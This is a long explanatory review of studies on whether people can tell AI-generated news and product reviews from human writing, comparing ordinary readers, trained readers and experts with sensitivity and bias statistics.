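Readability may be an even worse guide. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, gave 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts in many genres, one by a person and one by GPT-4o. The preprint, *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), adds that readers found the human text more readable in only about 30% of pairs, but tended to assume that a person had written the more readable one. A reader who relied only on that assumption would be right about 30% of the time.

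It is less certain whether news readers make this mistake, but there is reason to think they could. In *Perceived quality of AI-generated and human-written news*, journalism students in China and Vietnam rated AI-generated news slightly more readable than human-written news. The gap was larger for how well the headline fitted the story, where AI-generated news scored 5.60 and human-written news scored 5.00. The students were rating quality, so the experiment does not show which articles they would have thought a human wrote.

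### Worse than chance, or inclined to answer "human"?

Frank and colleagues report how often readers rated each kind of news as human, which is enough to separate sensitivity from bias. The table counts every other rating, including any undecided one, as "machine". The last three columns give d′, c and macro-F1, calculated from these ratings.

| Readers | Machine news called "machine" | Human news called "machine" | Sensitivity, d′ | Bias, c | Macro-F1 |
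|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 29.7% | 27.3% | 0.07 | +0.57 | 49% |
| Germany | 40.7% | 32.5% | 0.22 | +0.34 | 53% |
| China | 37.3% | 32.1% | 0.14 | +0.39 | 51% |

Sensitivity is low in all three countries but never negative. The bias towards answering "human" is much larger than the sensitivity, and it takes the Americans' macro-F1 below 50% even though they were right slightly more than half the time. So a large group of readers can score below 50% on news, as most of the five men in AuTexTification did, without mistaking the signs of machine writing for signs of human writing.

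The Americans' accuracy on 30 articles had a standard deviation of 9.4 percentage points, close to the roughly eight or nine that blind guessing alone would produce. Their near-chance average is therefore unlikely to come from combining one group that detects machine text well with another that usually mislabels it.

The same bias appears in the other experiments. Readers of GPT-3 news in the study by Clark and colleagues answered "human" about 66% of the time and identified only 37% of the machine-written articles. They must therefore have called about 32% of the real articles machine-written, so their sensitivity was small but positive.

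*Interrupting the Chain* describes some results as below chance, including 44.6% for true machine-written news and 47.8% for quick answers. Nearly all the items were machine-written, so these figures are effectively detection rates. The researchers report no false alarm rate to compare them with, so a tendency to answer "human" could explain them.

The overall detection rate of 58.4% in that paper is also doubtful. The rate was 47.8% for the faster half of the answers and 56.4% for the slower half, and an overall rate cannot be higher than both.

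None of these larger experiments shows that ordinary readers are truly worse than chance at recognising machine-written news. Individual articles can mislead most of their readers, and some clues suggest the wrong answer, but neither effect has brought average sensitivity below zero.

The habit of answering "human" may be sensible outside the laboratory. Frank and colleagues did not tell their readers that half the articles were machine-written. The University of Maryland's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed* reports that only 9.1% of 186,000 newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 were wholly or partly AI-generated. Someone who called them all human-written would have been right about 91% of the time.

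## How well do ordinary readers do on product reviews?

Before 2019, readers could tell machine-generated reviews from human ones about two thirds of the time. In experiments with GPT-4 and OpenAI's later o1, they have done no better than guessing, although visitors to a public quiz in 2026 scored higher. The model explains only part of this, because readers also do much worse when the person running it has deliberately copied the habits of real reviewers.

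### Reviews from early generators

In 2017, computer scientists at the University of Chicago trained a neural network on Yelp reviews. Users found its reviews indistinguishable from human ones and just as useful, according to The University of Chicago Magazine. Researchers at Aalto University (2018) tested several generator settings by showing crowd workers equal numbers of real and machine-generated reviews. With the most deceptive settings, the workers caught only 68 of 171 machine reviews (40%). This was the lowest result among the settings tested, so it may partly reflect luck.

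Readers did better in a much larger experiment, *Judge the Judges* (Gârbacea, Carton and colleagues, 2019). The researchers collected reviews from 12 generators, 11 of which they had trained on Amazon reviews of books, electronics and films. They mixed 1,800 machine-generated reviews with 1,800 human ones and had each of 900 crowd workers judge ten of each kind. Each review was judged by five workers, for a total of 18,000 judgements. The last two rows below are calculated from the reported rates.

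| | Individual readers | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 66.6% | 72.6% |
| Machine reviews called "machine" | 54.3% | 57.0% |
| Human reviews called "machine" | 21.0% | 11.7% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.91 | 1.37 |
| Bias, c | +0.35 | +0.51 |

Taking the majority vote of five readers improved accuracy mainly on the human-written reviews. Individual readers judged those correctly 79% of the time, so three or more of the five were rarely wrong about the same review. Readers were split almost evenly on the machine-generated reviews, so voting helped little, and the majority still missed 43% of them.

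Some generators fooled people far more often than others. The most successful one used context, such as which product it was reviewing. Four others were generative adversarial networks, in which a generator is trained to fool a detector. Their reviews were among the hardest for software to detect, but people spotted them easily. The generators with the least varied output fooled people most and software least. A person who reads one bland review can't tell that the same generator has written hundreds like it, but a program trained on thousands of reviews can learn the pattern.

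Gârbacea and colleagues asked the workers why they had called reviews machine-written. The main reasons were grammatical errors, badly chosen words, repeated phrases and contradictions. Some workers also distrusted reviews that were formal, unemotional or vague. Newer models make far fewer obvious mistakes, so readers have lost many of the clues that worked in this experiment.

Readers performed close to chance when the generated reviews were fluent. In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) generated reviews with the smallest version of GPT-2, both as released and after further training on Amazon or Yelp reviews, and with two generators of an older design. A second program can discard generated reviews whose positive or negative tone differs from that of the original review. The researchers showed 80 volunteers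 four reviews at a time, each cut to three sentences, and asked which one was real.

The volunteers averaged 27.5% accuracy on this task, where guessing would average 25%. Their accuracy ranged from 20.8% to 34.6% across the four generators and two websites. The average corresponds to a d′ of about 0.1, or 52% accuracy on single texts. Fluency was a poor guide to authorship, at least on Amazon, where the volunteers rated the real reviews less fluent than those from any of the generators.

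### Restaurant reviews from GPT-3

Gambetti and Han (2023), in *Combat AI With AI*, used reviews by "elite" Yelp members, whom the website vets. The researchers asked GPT-3 to write a review using a restaurant's name and a member's review as notes. Eighty people practised on 15 pairs of reviews and then judged 38 more. For each pair, they could pick the review they thought was machine-generated or answer that they were unsure.

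Ordinary readers' accuracy on pairs of product reviews was 57.1%, equivalent to about 55% on single texts. They chose "unsure" 11% of the time. If the 57.1% counts those answers as errors, readers were right on about 64% of the pairs they decided, which would be equivalent to 60% on single texts.

People did best when both reviews were about the same restaurant:

| Pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same restaurant, shorter reviews | 61.9% |
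| Same restaurant, longer reviews | 61.4% |
| Different restaurants, shorter reviews | 55.1% |
| Different restaurants, longer reviews | 50.8% |

Only the longer reviews of different restaurants differed significantly from the same-restaurant pairs. This may be because differences in style are easier to see when both reviews describe the same place and less of the contrast comes from the food or the service. Shoppers usually lack this help, since nobody tells them that exactly one of two reviews is machine-generated.

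### How GPT-4 came to seem more human than people

Kovács (2024), in *The Turing test of online reviews*, began with a small pilot experiment in which GPT-4 imitated Yelp reviews. According to Wells (2024), in *The chef is human. The reviewer isn't*, the imitations fooled few people because the prose was too perfect. Participants recognised the human reviews by their typing errors, misspellings and words in capitals. For his main experiments, Kovács therefore told GPT-4 to include such features and to write more briefly.

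In the first experiment, 151 people each judged 20 reviews from a collection of 100 real and 100 machine-generated ones. The real reviews dated from 2019, before modern chatbots existed. The Association of American Universities' *AI Can Write a More Believable Restaurant Review Than a Human Can* reports that six participants earned a bonus for getting at least 16 right. Yale Alumni Magazine's *AI gives itself five stars* reports that participants were right about half the time.

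Six bonuses are more than we would expect from guessing. Someone flipping a coin has a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 out of 20 right, so about one person in a group of 151 would win by luck. A few participants may therefore have had some real ability, though not necessarily much. Someone who is right 60% of the time in the long run would win the bonus in about one test out of 20.

For the second experiment, Kovács took ten reviews of each of 100 restaurants and had GPT-4 write new ones without reusing their wording. Another 150 people rated reviews on a five-point scale from "most likely human" to "most likely AI". They judged 64% of the machine-generated reviews to be human, but only 53% of the human ones. Counting every other rating as "machine" gives a detection rate of 36% and a false alarm rate of 47%, so

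d′ = z(36%) − z(47%) = −0.28.

Response bias cannot explain a score this far below zero, and with 150 readers, chance is unlikely to explain it either. Readers must have taken features of the machine-generated reviews as signs of a human writer. This is understandable, because GPT-4 had been told to make typing errors and use capitals. None of the large experiments on news produced a negative sensitivity, so the clearest case of ordinary readers doing worse than chance comes from reviews, even though reviews were supposed to be easier to judge.

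Readers often made errors, whatever the review's rating, emotional tone or length. Gender, education and expertise in AI made no difference either, though younger people did somewhat better. Wells, a restaurant critic, took the test expecting to recognise real diners by their small, concrete details, and got seven out of 20. Someone guessing would score seven or lower about 13% of the time, so his score alone proves little. He said he did badly because GPT-4 had built its reviews from details that real customers had reported.

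### Fifty Amazon reviews and 288 readers

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, tested ordinary product reviews instead of restaurant reviews. They analysed 1,000 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen goods, which averaged 30 words and usually contained a misspelling. Then they gave OpenAI's o1 model information about real products and had it write reviews that resembled the human ones in length, tone and number of mistakes.

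The test contained 25 human and 25 machine-generated reviews. The machine-generated ones were longer, averaging 66 words against 36, but their lengths varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. A sample of British adults, representative in age, sex and ethnicity, judged all 50 reviews, each shown with information about the product. After exclusions, there were 14,400 judgements from 288 people.

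They were right 50.8% of the time. They recognised 65.8% of the human reviews but only 35.8% of the machine-generated ones. The false alarm rate was therefore 34.2%, which gives

d′ = z(35.8%) − z(34.2%) = −0.36 + 0.41 ≈ 0.04.

The readers called machine-generated reviews "fake" barely more often than human ones. Their bias towards answering "real" (c = +0.39) was much larger than their sensitivity, and it lowered their macro-F1 to 49.7%. By that measure they would seem to do worse than chance on reviews, as most of the five men in AuTexTification did on news.

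Individual scores showed no sign of a sizeable group of skilled readers. Their standard deviation was eight percentage points, close to the roughly seven that guessing on 50 reviews would produce. Education and familiarity with language models did not predict accuracy, and older people did only slightly worse than younger ones.

The readers overestimated their accuracy, with an average confidence of 67, and more confident readers were no more accurate than the others. They received no feedback during the test. Their accuracy rose slowly until about the 35th review and then stayed around 51.5%, while their confidence fell steadily.

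The large number of readers makes the result precise for these 50 reviews, but not for reviews in general. If Meng and colleagues had happened to draw 25 machine-generated reviews that were easier to spot, all 288 readers would have done better. The machine-generated reviews also all came from one model with one set of instructions.

### Distrust of praise

The star rating predicted people's answers better than any other feature Meng and colleagues measured. The more stars a review had, the more often readers called it fake, whether a person or a machine had written it. Higher ratings went with lower accuracy on the human reviews (a correlation of −0.72) and higher accuracy on the machine-generated ones (0.75). Readers were also somewhat more likely to recognise a human review if it contained mistakes, although with only 25 human reviews that could be chance.

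In this experiment, the human reviews averaged 4.4 stars and the machine-generated ones 3.9, so a reader who assumed the most enthusiastic reviews were fake would have done slightly worse than one who guessed. The difference in stars was small enough to arise by chance, but it may have slightly lowered the readers' accuracy, which was 50.8%.

The same suspicion makes more sense outside the experiment. Meng and colleagues cite a British government study that found at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms was probably fake, and that most of these were positive. But in that study, a "fake" review is one that does not reflect a genuine experience, and people write many such reviews.

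The instructions may have led readers to confuse authorship with honesty. Meng and colleagues asked them to imagine flagging suspicious reviews for Amazon, and labelled the two answers "Real" (human-written) and "Fake" (machine-generated). A reader who thought a person had been paid to write a glowing review might well have chosen "Fake". Asking whether a person or a machine wrote the review would have avoided this.

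### Dishonest reviews by human writers

Researchers were studying dishonest reviews long before language models could write convincing ones. In 2011, Ott and colleagues compared invented five-star hotel reviews with genuine reviews from TripAdvisor. People had written both kinds, so readers had to judge whether the reviewer was lying. Gambetti and Han report that human accuracy on this task was 61%, compared with more than 85% for software. In three similar studies they cite, human accuracy ranged from 52% to 65%.

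Readers' scores on paid reviews look similar to their scores on machine-generated ones. Researchers should not pool the results, though, because someone who is good at spotting exaggerated praise might catch paid reviewers and still miss a machine-generated complaint.

### Chatbots as judges

Meng and colleagues gave seven chatbots the same 50 reviews, three times each, and the chatbots did no better than ordinary readers. None was right more than about half the time. Together they identified only 9% of the machine-generated reviews, because most of them called almost everything real. Grok-3 answered "real" every time. The o1 model, which had written the machine-generated reviews, recognised about 1% of them.

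DeepSeek-R1 made a different mistake, labeling 61% of the human reviews as fake but only 31% of the machine-generated ones. It may have mistaken signs of human writing for signs of machine writing and vice versa, although 50 reviews are too few to be sure. The chatbots tended to accept long, detailed reviews as real, which made them more accurate on human reviews and less accurate on machine-generated ones.

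All seven chatbots date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. As in Laubrock's experiment, the seven chatbots' answers may understate how well they could tell the two kinds of text apart.

Programs trained on reviews have done much better than people. According to Meng and colleagues, people struggled to identify machine-generated product reviews in a 2022 study by Salminen and colleagues, while a specially trained model did well. The program Gambetti and Han trained on GPT-3's restaurant reviews was 95.5% accurate on new ones, compared with 57.1% for people judging pairs. A ready-made detector from OpenAI was 76.8% accurate. Training may help less when the detector's makers don't know which model or instructions produced the reviews. Kovács's disguised GPT-4 reviews fooled both his readers and the detectors he tried.

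### A public quiz in 2026

Lancaster University's *Text editions* (2026) describes an online quiz called Bot or Not. Each participant sees 15 positive hotel reviews, drawn at random from a bank of 400, and labels each one human or AI-generated. The researchers replace every hotel's name with "Hotel XYZ" so that familiarity with a brand doesn't influence the answers. Because all the reviews are positive, participants can't rely on the star rating either.

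By 20 July 2026 the quiz had recorded 7,066 scored responses, averaging 9.71 out of 15, or 64.8%. If nobody favoured one answer and half the reviews were machine-generated, this would correspond to a d′ of about 0.76, far above the 0.04 that British readers achieved on Amazon reviews. With so many responses, the result can't be due to chance.

Participants' scores also varied more than chance alone would explain. If everyone had a 64.8% chance of being right on every review, the standard deviation would be about 1.85 points, but it was 2.24. Some participants may have been more skilled or received easier sets of reviews.

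Lancaster University's machine-generated reviews were probably easier to recognise than those in the experiments by Kovács and by Meng and colleagues. The university used three levels of instruction: a bare request for a positive review, a request that added specific details, and a request for many details and some typing errors. Only the third level resembles the instructions behind the reviews that fooled readers in the other two experiments. In Kovács's pilot, people also did well at recognising reviews that GPT-4 wrote from simpler instructions. The Lancaster researchers plan to study whether more elaborate instructions make reviews harder to detect, but their published average combines all three levels.

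The participants were unusual too, because they chose to take the quiz, some of them as part of their training. Most of the responses came after the *Guardian* published an article in July 2026 that opened with a miniature version of the quiz. The average was 60.7% in February, when there were only 589 responses. Later responses averaged about 65%, possibly because people had practised on the miniature version, were more interested in the subject, or had more experience with AI writing. Lancaster University itself warns that the results do not show how well the general population would do.

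### Is there still an advantage over news?

The table puts the main results on the single-text scale of sensitivity. The last row recalls the news results from Frank and colleagues.

| Experiment | Kind of text | Generator | Sensitivity, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gârbacea and colleagues | Product reviews | 12 early generators | 0.91 |
| Adelani and colleagues | Amazon and Yelp reviews | GPT-2 and two older designs | about 0.1 |
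| Gambetti and Han | Restaurant reviews | GPT-3 | 0.25, or 0.52 if "unsure" counts as wrong |
| Kovács, second experiment | Restaurant reviews | GPT-4, disguised | −0.28 |
| Meng and colleagues | Product reviews | o1, disguised | 0.04 |
| Lancaster University | Hotel reviews | Three levels of instruction | about 0.76, if answers were unbiased |
| Frank and colleagues | News | GPT-3 | 0.07 to 0.22 |

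The closest comparison between news and reviews uses text from GPT-3, and readers did somewhat better on the reviews. But the people judging restaurant reviews had practised on 15 pairs, and half of their test pairs were easier because both reviews described the same restaurant. On pairs about different restaurants, they averaged about 53%, roughly the same as the news readers. With GPT-2, readers did better on news. They were 57% accurate in the experiment by Clark and colleagues, compared with the equivalent of 52% on reviews for Adelani and colleagues, whose volunteers saw only three sentences of each review.

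Unlike AuTexTification, none of the experiments in the table gave the same people both news and reviews from the same model, so they cannot rule out that people are slightly better at judging one kind of text. But if people were reliably better at judging reviews, this should have shown in the results for GPT-4 and o1, and readers of those reviews scored at or below chance. The Lancaster quiz shows that some people can still recognise many machine-generated reviews in 2026, perhaps especially when nobody has tried hard to disguise them. Without a similar quiz on news, it gives no reason to think that reviews are easier to judge.

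## Can experienced or trained readers do better?

Some people recognise machine-written articles almost every time. The clearest cases are small groups of writers, editors and researchers who work with language models. Experts in a text's subject have no similar advantage. Brief instruction helps little, but readers can improve when they are told after each answer whether they were right. There appears to be no comparable test of skilled readers on product reviews or on text from 2026 models.

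### Five freelancers and 300 articles

For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) took 150 non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words from eight American publications, including the Associated Press, the New York Times and National Geographic. A language model wrote a counterpart to each, with the same title and a similar length. Readers judged the articles one at a time, in batches of 60, and explained every answer in a paragraph.

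The researchers began with five freelancers of varied backgrounds. Four rarely or never used language models for writing and scored close to chance. The fifth edited machine-generated text every day and made almost no mistakes. The researchers then hired four more people with backgrounds similar to the top scorer's, and all four did about as well on the same batch. These five "experts" went on to judge all 300 articles, without ever learning which of their answers were right.

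On the first batch, where GPT-4o wrote the machine articles, the experts caught an average of 92.7% of them and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones, for a d′ of about 3.3. The inexperienced readers caught 56.7% of the machine articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, for a d′ of about 0.1. They were nearly as confident as the experts, averaging 4.0 on a five-point scale against 4.4.

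The majority vote of the five experts was wrong on one article out of 300, which was written by o1-pro. Individual experts were less dependable. The table gives their detection rates for each batch, followed by their false alarm rates across all five batches.

| Reader | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro, disguised | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 90% | 7% |
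| 2 | 97% | 80% | 87% | 90% | 87% | 12% |
| 3 | 87% | 100% | 93% | 17% | 0% | 2% |
| 4 | 90% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| 5 | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 1% |
| Majority | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 0% |

Paraphrasing the machine articles made no visible difference. For the last batch, the researchers collected the experts' clues in a guide and told o1-pro to write articles that would get past someone using it. Four of the five experts still caught at least 87% of these articles. Reader 3, whose results on the first three batches gave no sign of trouble, caught none after taking informal wording as a sign of a human writer.

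The result is much stronger evidence about these articles than about people. The researchers chose the first expert because of a high score, so only the four later recruits provide evidence on whether this background gives people the skill. If only half of all such people had it, there would still be about a 6% chance that all four recruits would succeed. Most people like them can therefore probably do this, but some may not be able to.

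Each batch also contained both versions of every article, under the same title. A reader who noticed this could have compared them, which would make the task easier than judging each text on its own. The inexperienced readers had the same opportunity, but it did not help them.

### Nineteen researchers in nine languages

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, set out to find the upper limit of human detection. Their 19 readers ranged from final-year undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers. All had expertise in natural language processing, the field that builds language software, and judged texts in their native languages. Across 16 datasets in nine languages, their accuracy averaged 87.6%, but it varied a great deal:

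| Texts | Task | Readers per result | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News in six languages | Pairs | 1 or 2 | 80–100% |
| Chinese question-and-answer site | Pairs | 1 to 5 | 98–100% |
| English academic peer reviews | Pairs | 1 | 99.8% |
| Russian academic summaries | Single texts | 1 | 80.0% |
| Kazakh Wikipedia | Pairs | 2 | 79.7% |
| Vietnamese Wikipedia | Pairs | 1 | 50.7% |
| Arabic dialect tweets | Single texts | 1 | 50.1% |

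The peer reviews are researchers' assessments of scientific papers. They have little in common with customers' product reviews, so the near-perfect score on them is not evidence that readers would do as well on product reviews.

Most of the scores are higher than they would be on single texts, because 17 of the 21 results that the researchers list come from ordinary pairs with one human text and one machine text. The nine news results average 92.5%, which corresponds to about 85% on single texts. The lowest, 80.3% on Vietnamese news, corresponds to about 73%. Even after this correction, the readers did far better than the ordinary news readers in Frank and colleagues' surveys.

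Sixteen of the 21 results came from only one reader each. One person scored 50.7% on Vietnamese Wikipedia, but the texts may have been unusually hard or the reader unusually weak. There was also no group of inexperienced readers, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy came from expertise and how much from easy material. The material can matter. On Italian news, the same reader was right on 88% of pairs when the machine text came from a small model adapted to Italian, and on 100% when it came from the much more capable GPT-4o.

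Expertise did not help much with the Arabic tweets. Depending on the dialect, the reader caught 29% to 56% of the machine-generated tweets and wrongly flagged 19% to 48% of the human-written ones. That gives a d′ of 0.12 to 0.33, similar to that of ordinary people reading news.

A background in language technology doesn't guarantee success with longer texts either. In *M4*, Wang, Mansurov and colleagues (2023) asked six people with this background to judge whether individual texts were written by a human or by ChatGPT. On answers from a Reddit forum, where each person judged about 17 texts, their accuracy ranged from 41% to 94%. Someone guessing at random would score 41% or lower about a third of the time, but 94% or higher only about once in 7,000 tests.

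The six readers' scores had a standard deviation twice the roughly ten points expected if all six had been equally skilled. Some of the difference may come from the texts, since the six did not all read the same ones. The best reader was very familiar with how language models generate text, while the only native English speaker scored 69%. Four of the six also judged scientific abstracts, scoring from 60% to 84%. That range is narrower than the first partly because the researchers had left out the best and worst readers.

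### What a few minutes of training can do

To test whether detection can be taught, Clark and colleagues tried three short training methods on 1,170 new readers, then gave them the same GPT-3 texts that untrained readers had failed to detect. The first method was written advice about which clues help and which mislead. The second was three practice texts, each followed by the right answer and an explanation. The third showed each practice text beside a counterpart from the other source, human or machine.

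Accuracy rose from 50% to 52% with the advice, 55% with the practice texts and 53% with the comparisons. Only the practice texts made a statistically significant difference, and only when Clark and colleagues combined all the domains. The practice texts raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on stories, 6.2 on recipes and 1.9 on news.

On news, the practice texts mostly made readers more suspicious. Their detection rate rose from 37% to 45%, but judging by the share of "human" answers, their false alarm rate rose almost as much, from about 32% to 39%. On stories, the detection rate rose from 36% to 53% while the false alarm rate stayed at about 40%, so those readers had become better at telling the two sources apart. Clark and colleagues suggest that the examples helped overcome a belief that machines cannot be creative, which would matter less for news.

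In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2023) gave people much more practice by turning detection into a game. Each ten-sentence passage starts out human-written, and a model usually takes over at some point. Players see one sentence at a time and try to stop at the first machine-generated one. Players chose exactly the right sentence 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. They averaged 2.08 out of five points per round, but some averaged more than 3.8.

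The players were students in two sections of a university course on artificial intelligence. One section received a fixed amount of extra credit and basic instructions. The other received credit in proportion to its score and a detailed guide to the mistakes models make. Scores in the second section rose as students played more rounds (a correlation of 0.53), while scores in the first did not (−0.05).

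Both sections saw the right answer after every round, so practice with feedback was not enough for students who were not rewarded for their score. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the reward from that of the guide. In a survey afterwards, however, whether a player had read the guide predicted their score better than any other answer.

Genre made a modest difference. Machine-generated recipes were easier to spot than news or stories, because players could check each step against the list of ingredients. The game did not include reviews. Most of the passages came from versions of GPT-2, whose errors are a poor guide to those of current models. A later round with GPT-3 was inconclusive.

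### Learning from feedback

In a newer experiment, Milička and colleagues isolated the effect of feedback by randomly dividing Czech readers into two groups. Everyone judged 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words, but only one group saw the right answer after each pair. The preprint, *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, reports that the group with feedback averaged 65.1% correct, against 55.4% for the group without it. The equivalent scores for judging single texts would be about 61% and 54%.

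The readers who got feedback kept improving. Their odds of a right answer grew by about 5% with each pair, enough to take someone from 55% on the first pair to about 74% on the last. The other group did not improve. This fits what Bogaert and colleagues found, as their readers did no better after four weeks, and what Meng and colleagues found, as their readers received no feedback and stayed close to chance through 50 reviews.

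Feedback seems to work partly by correcting mistaken beliefs. Without it, several readers were consistently wrong, as if they had taken signs of machine writing for signs of human writing. The preprint reports no such cluster among readers who got feedback. Readers without feedback also made the most errors at the highest level of confidence, where they were right less than half the time. Among those who got feedback, the most confident readers did much better.

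Milička and colleagues tested readers in one session, so how long the benefit lasts is uncertain. It is also uncertain whether the benefit carries over to another model, because all the machine passages came from GPT-4o, with a single prompt and the same settings. The passages covered many genres, so the average gain may not apply to news or product reviews.

### Exposure or ability?

The success of Russell and colleagues' experts suggests that people learn to recognise machine writing by using language models, but larger studies do not find such a simple relationship. Familiarity with language models did not predict accuracy among Meng and colleagues' 288 review readers, and how often the Czech readers used AI made no difference in either group.

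Loth and colleagues did find that self-reported familiarity correlated with accuracy (0.35), but they asked about familiarity with fake news, not with AI. Since nearly all their texts were machine-generated, the correlation may only mean that people who know a lot about fake news answer "machine" more often. The same problem affects the practice effect they report, in which accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 items and declined after about 30.

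The kind of use may matter more than the amount. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day has no reason to study its prose. Russell and colleagues' experts used language models for editing, copywriting or creative writing, which means reading the output critically and changing what sounds wrong. But people who do this work professionally may have been good at judging style before they used a language model. Nobody has yet taken a random group of people, had half of them edit machine-generated text for some months and then tested everyone.

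Literary training seems to affect what readers notice. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports an experiment in which 28 readers with postgraduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers compared human and machine-written passages. When the model worked from prompts alone, the trained readers' odds of preferring the machine's passage for writing quality were about one to eight. The other readers preferred the machine's writing.

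*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) describes interviews with 21 writers who learned that they had preferred machine-generated text. Many said they could no longer confidently tell high-quality AI writing from human writing. Their preferences alone, however, don't show whether they could identify which text was machine-generated.

### Professionals reading texts from their own field

Subject knowledge might seem a better qualification than experience with chatbots. A surgeon should notice a false note in a surgical paper, just as a lecturer should recognise what students write. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies of text, images and voices from 2025 and 2026, and many of the professionals in them did poorly on texts from their own field:

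| Readers | Texts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 20 oral and facial surgeons | Surgical manuscripts | 54% correct |
| 17 medical school admissions readers | Applicants' personal statements | 56% correct |
| 63 German university lecturers | Academic writing | 57% of machine texts and 64% of human texts correct |
| 45 mental health clinicians | Psychological advice | Could not tell them apart |
| 20 university teachers of English | Translations into Arabic | 28% of machine translations recognised |

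The lecturers' figures give a d′ of about 0.53, which is modest but better than most ordinary readers managed on news. Two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy programme were exceptions, with 97% and 99% accuracy on personal statements. Two poets also both identified a machine-generated poem, but that could easily be luck.

The review probably understates what people can do. Ramos counts each reader as one observation when calculating margins of error, however many texts they judged. This makes the margins for small panels so wide that even the two assessors who scored 97% and 99% do not count as clearly above chance. Ramos also screened only the first 1,200 of 22,541 search results, and the review's 30 studies do not include the one by Russell and colleagues. Still, the low scores across several professions make it unlikely that subject knowledge is enough.

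A test with student essays supports the same conclusion. *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* reports that 35 experts in medicine and the humanities judged 70% of pairs correctly, equivalent to about 64% on single texts. Neither familiarity with the topic nor years of teaching made a significant difference, but the test included only 69 decisions and could have missed a moderate effect.

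These professionals knew what a good text in their field looks like, but a language model can produce one. Knowing how a model's writing tends to differ from a person's is a separate matter, and a surgeon has little occasion to learn it.

### Product reviews and the models of 2026

None of the expert readers described here judged product reviews. The two studies of restaurant reviews that Ramos includes used ordinary consumers or other adults, who were right about half the time. These studies therefore provide no direct evidence that experience with language models helps people spot machine-written reviews.

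Meng and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt, because their readers' scores varied little more than guesses would. If some readers had been right 93% of the time, like the better experts in Russell and colleagues' test, they could have made up only about one in a hundred without noticeably widening the spread of scores. People who often write with language models are probably more common than that in Britain, so either most of them lack the skill or it does not work on short reviews that a model has written to imitate real customers. The articles in Russell and colleagues' test were much longer.

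*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviews that accuse books about AI of being machine-written. Readers of such books may well use language models themselves, but it is unclear whether they recognise machine writing or merely suspect it, because the accusations alone are not evidence of who wrote the books.

The evidence only covers models up to about the beginning of 2025. The most advanced model Russell and colleagues used was o1-pro, and Wang, Xing and colleagues used models such as GPT-4o. Reader 3's failure on o1-pro shows that a single new model can make a successful method useless, although the other four experts adjusted without feedback.

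Machine-written text from 2026 still has features that software can recognise. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested current models as detectors. The team included all three researchers from the freelancer study. On a collection of news, essays, fiction and other texts, Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of the fully machine-generated ones and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written ones. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified the company behind 98% of the stories, news articles and opinion pieces written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

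The models also generated explanations for their answers, often citing features that earlier studies of AI writing had identified. An experienced reader could in principle learn to notice the same features. But Desai and colleagues compared the models with trained detectors, not people, and their collection contained academic peer reviews but no product reviews.

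## Does the kind of text cause the difference?

No study has shown that news is harder to judge than product reviews simply because it is news. Studies of the two domains differ in their models, prompts, text lengths, tasks, readers and human-written texts, and any of these differences could produce a gap as large as the one in dispute. Milička and colleagues call the earlier experiments "incomparable in almost every aspect". Better-controlled comparisons find some kinds of text harder than others, but which kinds depends on the judge.

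### What else differs between the studies

The choice of generator alone could determine whether news or product reviews look easier to judge. Readers were 67% accurate on product reviews from the early generators that Gârbacea and colleagues tested, while Frank and colleagues' American readers were 52% accurate on news from GPT-3, which makes reviews look easier. But readers were 57% accurate on GPT-2's news in the study by Clark and colleagues and 51% accurate on o1's reviews in the study by Meng and colleagues, which makes news look easier. In both pairs, readers did worse on text from the newer model. However, a newer or larger model does not always make a difference. Loth and colleagues found that readers rated news from open models with as few as seven billion parameters much like news from GPT-4o.

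The prompt also affects how hard machine-written text is to detect. Participants in the Lancaster quiz scored 65% on hotel reviews, some of which came from a bare request, while Meng and colleagues' readers scored 51% on reviews that o1 had written to match real ones. Both studies used reviews, but if one had used news, the 14-point gap would have looked like an effect of domain. Prompts affect automated detectors too. In *C-HAT-Bench*, the detector BLOOMZ-3B had an almost perfect AUROC of 0.998 when the prompt gave only a topic and a length, but 0.771 when the prompt also specified the facts, structure and style.

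Reviews could seem harder to judge than news articles because they are usually shorter. This may be why readers of GPT-2's text did slightly worse on Adelani and colleagues' three-sentence reviews than on Clark and colleagues' longer news passages. *Automatic Detection of Machine Generated Text* (2020) examines 100 of GPT-2's Amazon reviews that a detector mistook for human writing. Of these, 73 were fluent, and 27 of the fluent ones were very short, with a median of 24 words. The survey doesn't include the number of short reviews the detector caught, so its figures don't prove that shortness caused the mistakes.

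Readers score higher when they judge texts in pairs than when they judge them one at a time, even if they are no better at detection. Gambetti and Han's readers may have been about ten points more accurate on the pairs of GPT-3 restaurant reviews they felt able to decide than Frank and colleagues' German readers were on single GPT-3 news articles. Converting the paired score to the single-text scale removes about four of those points.

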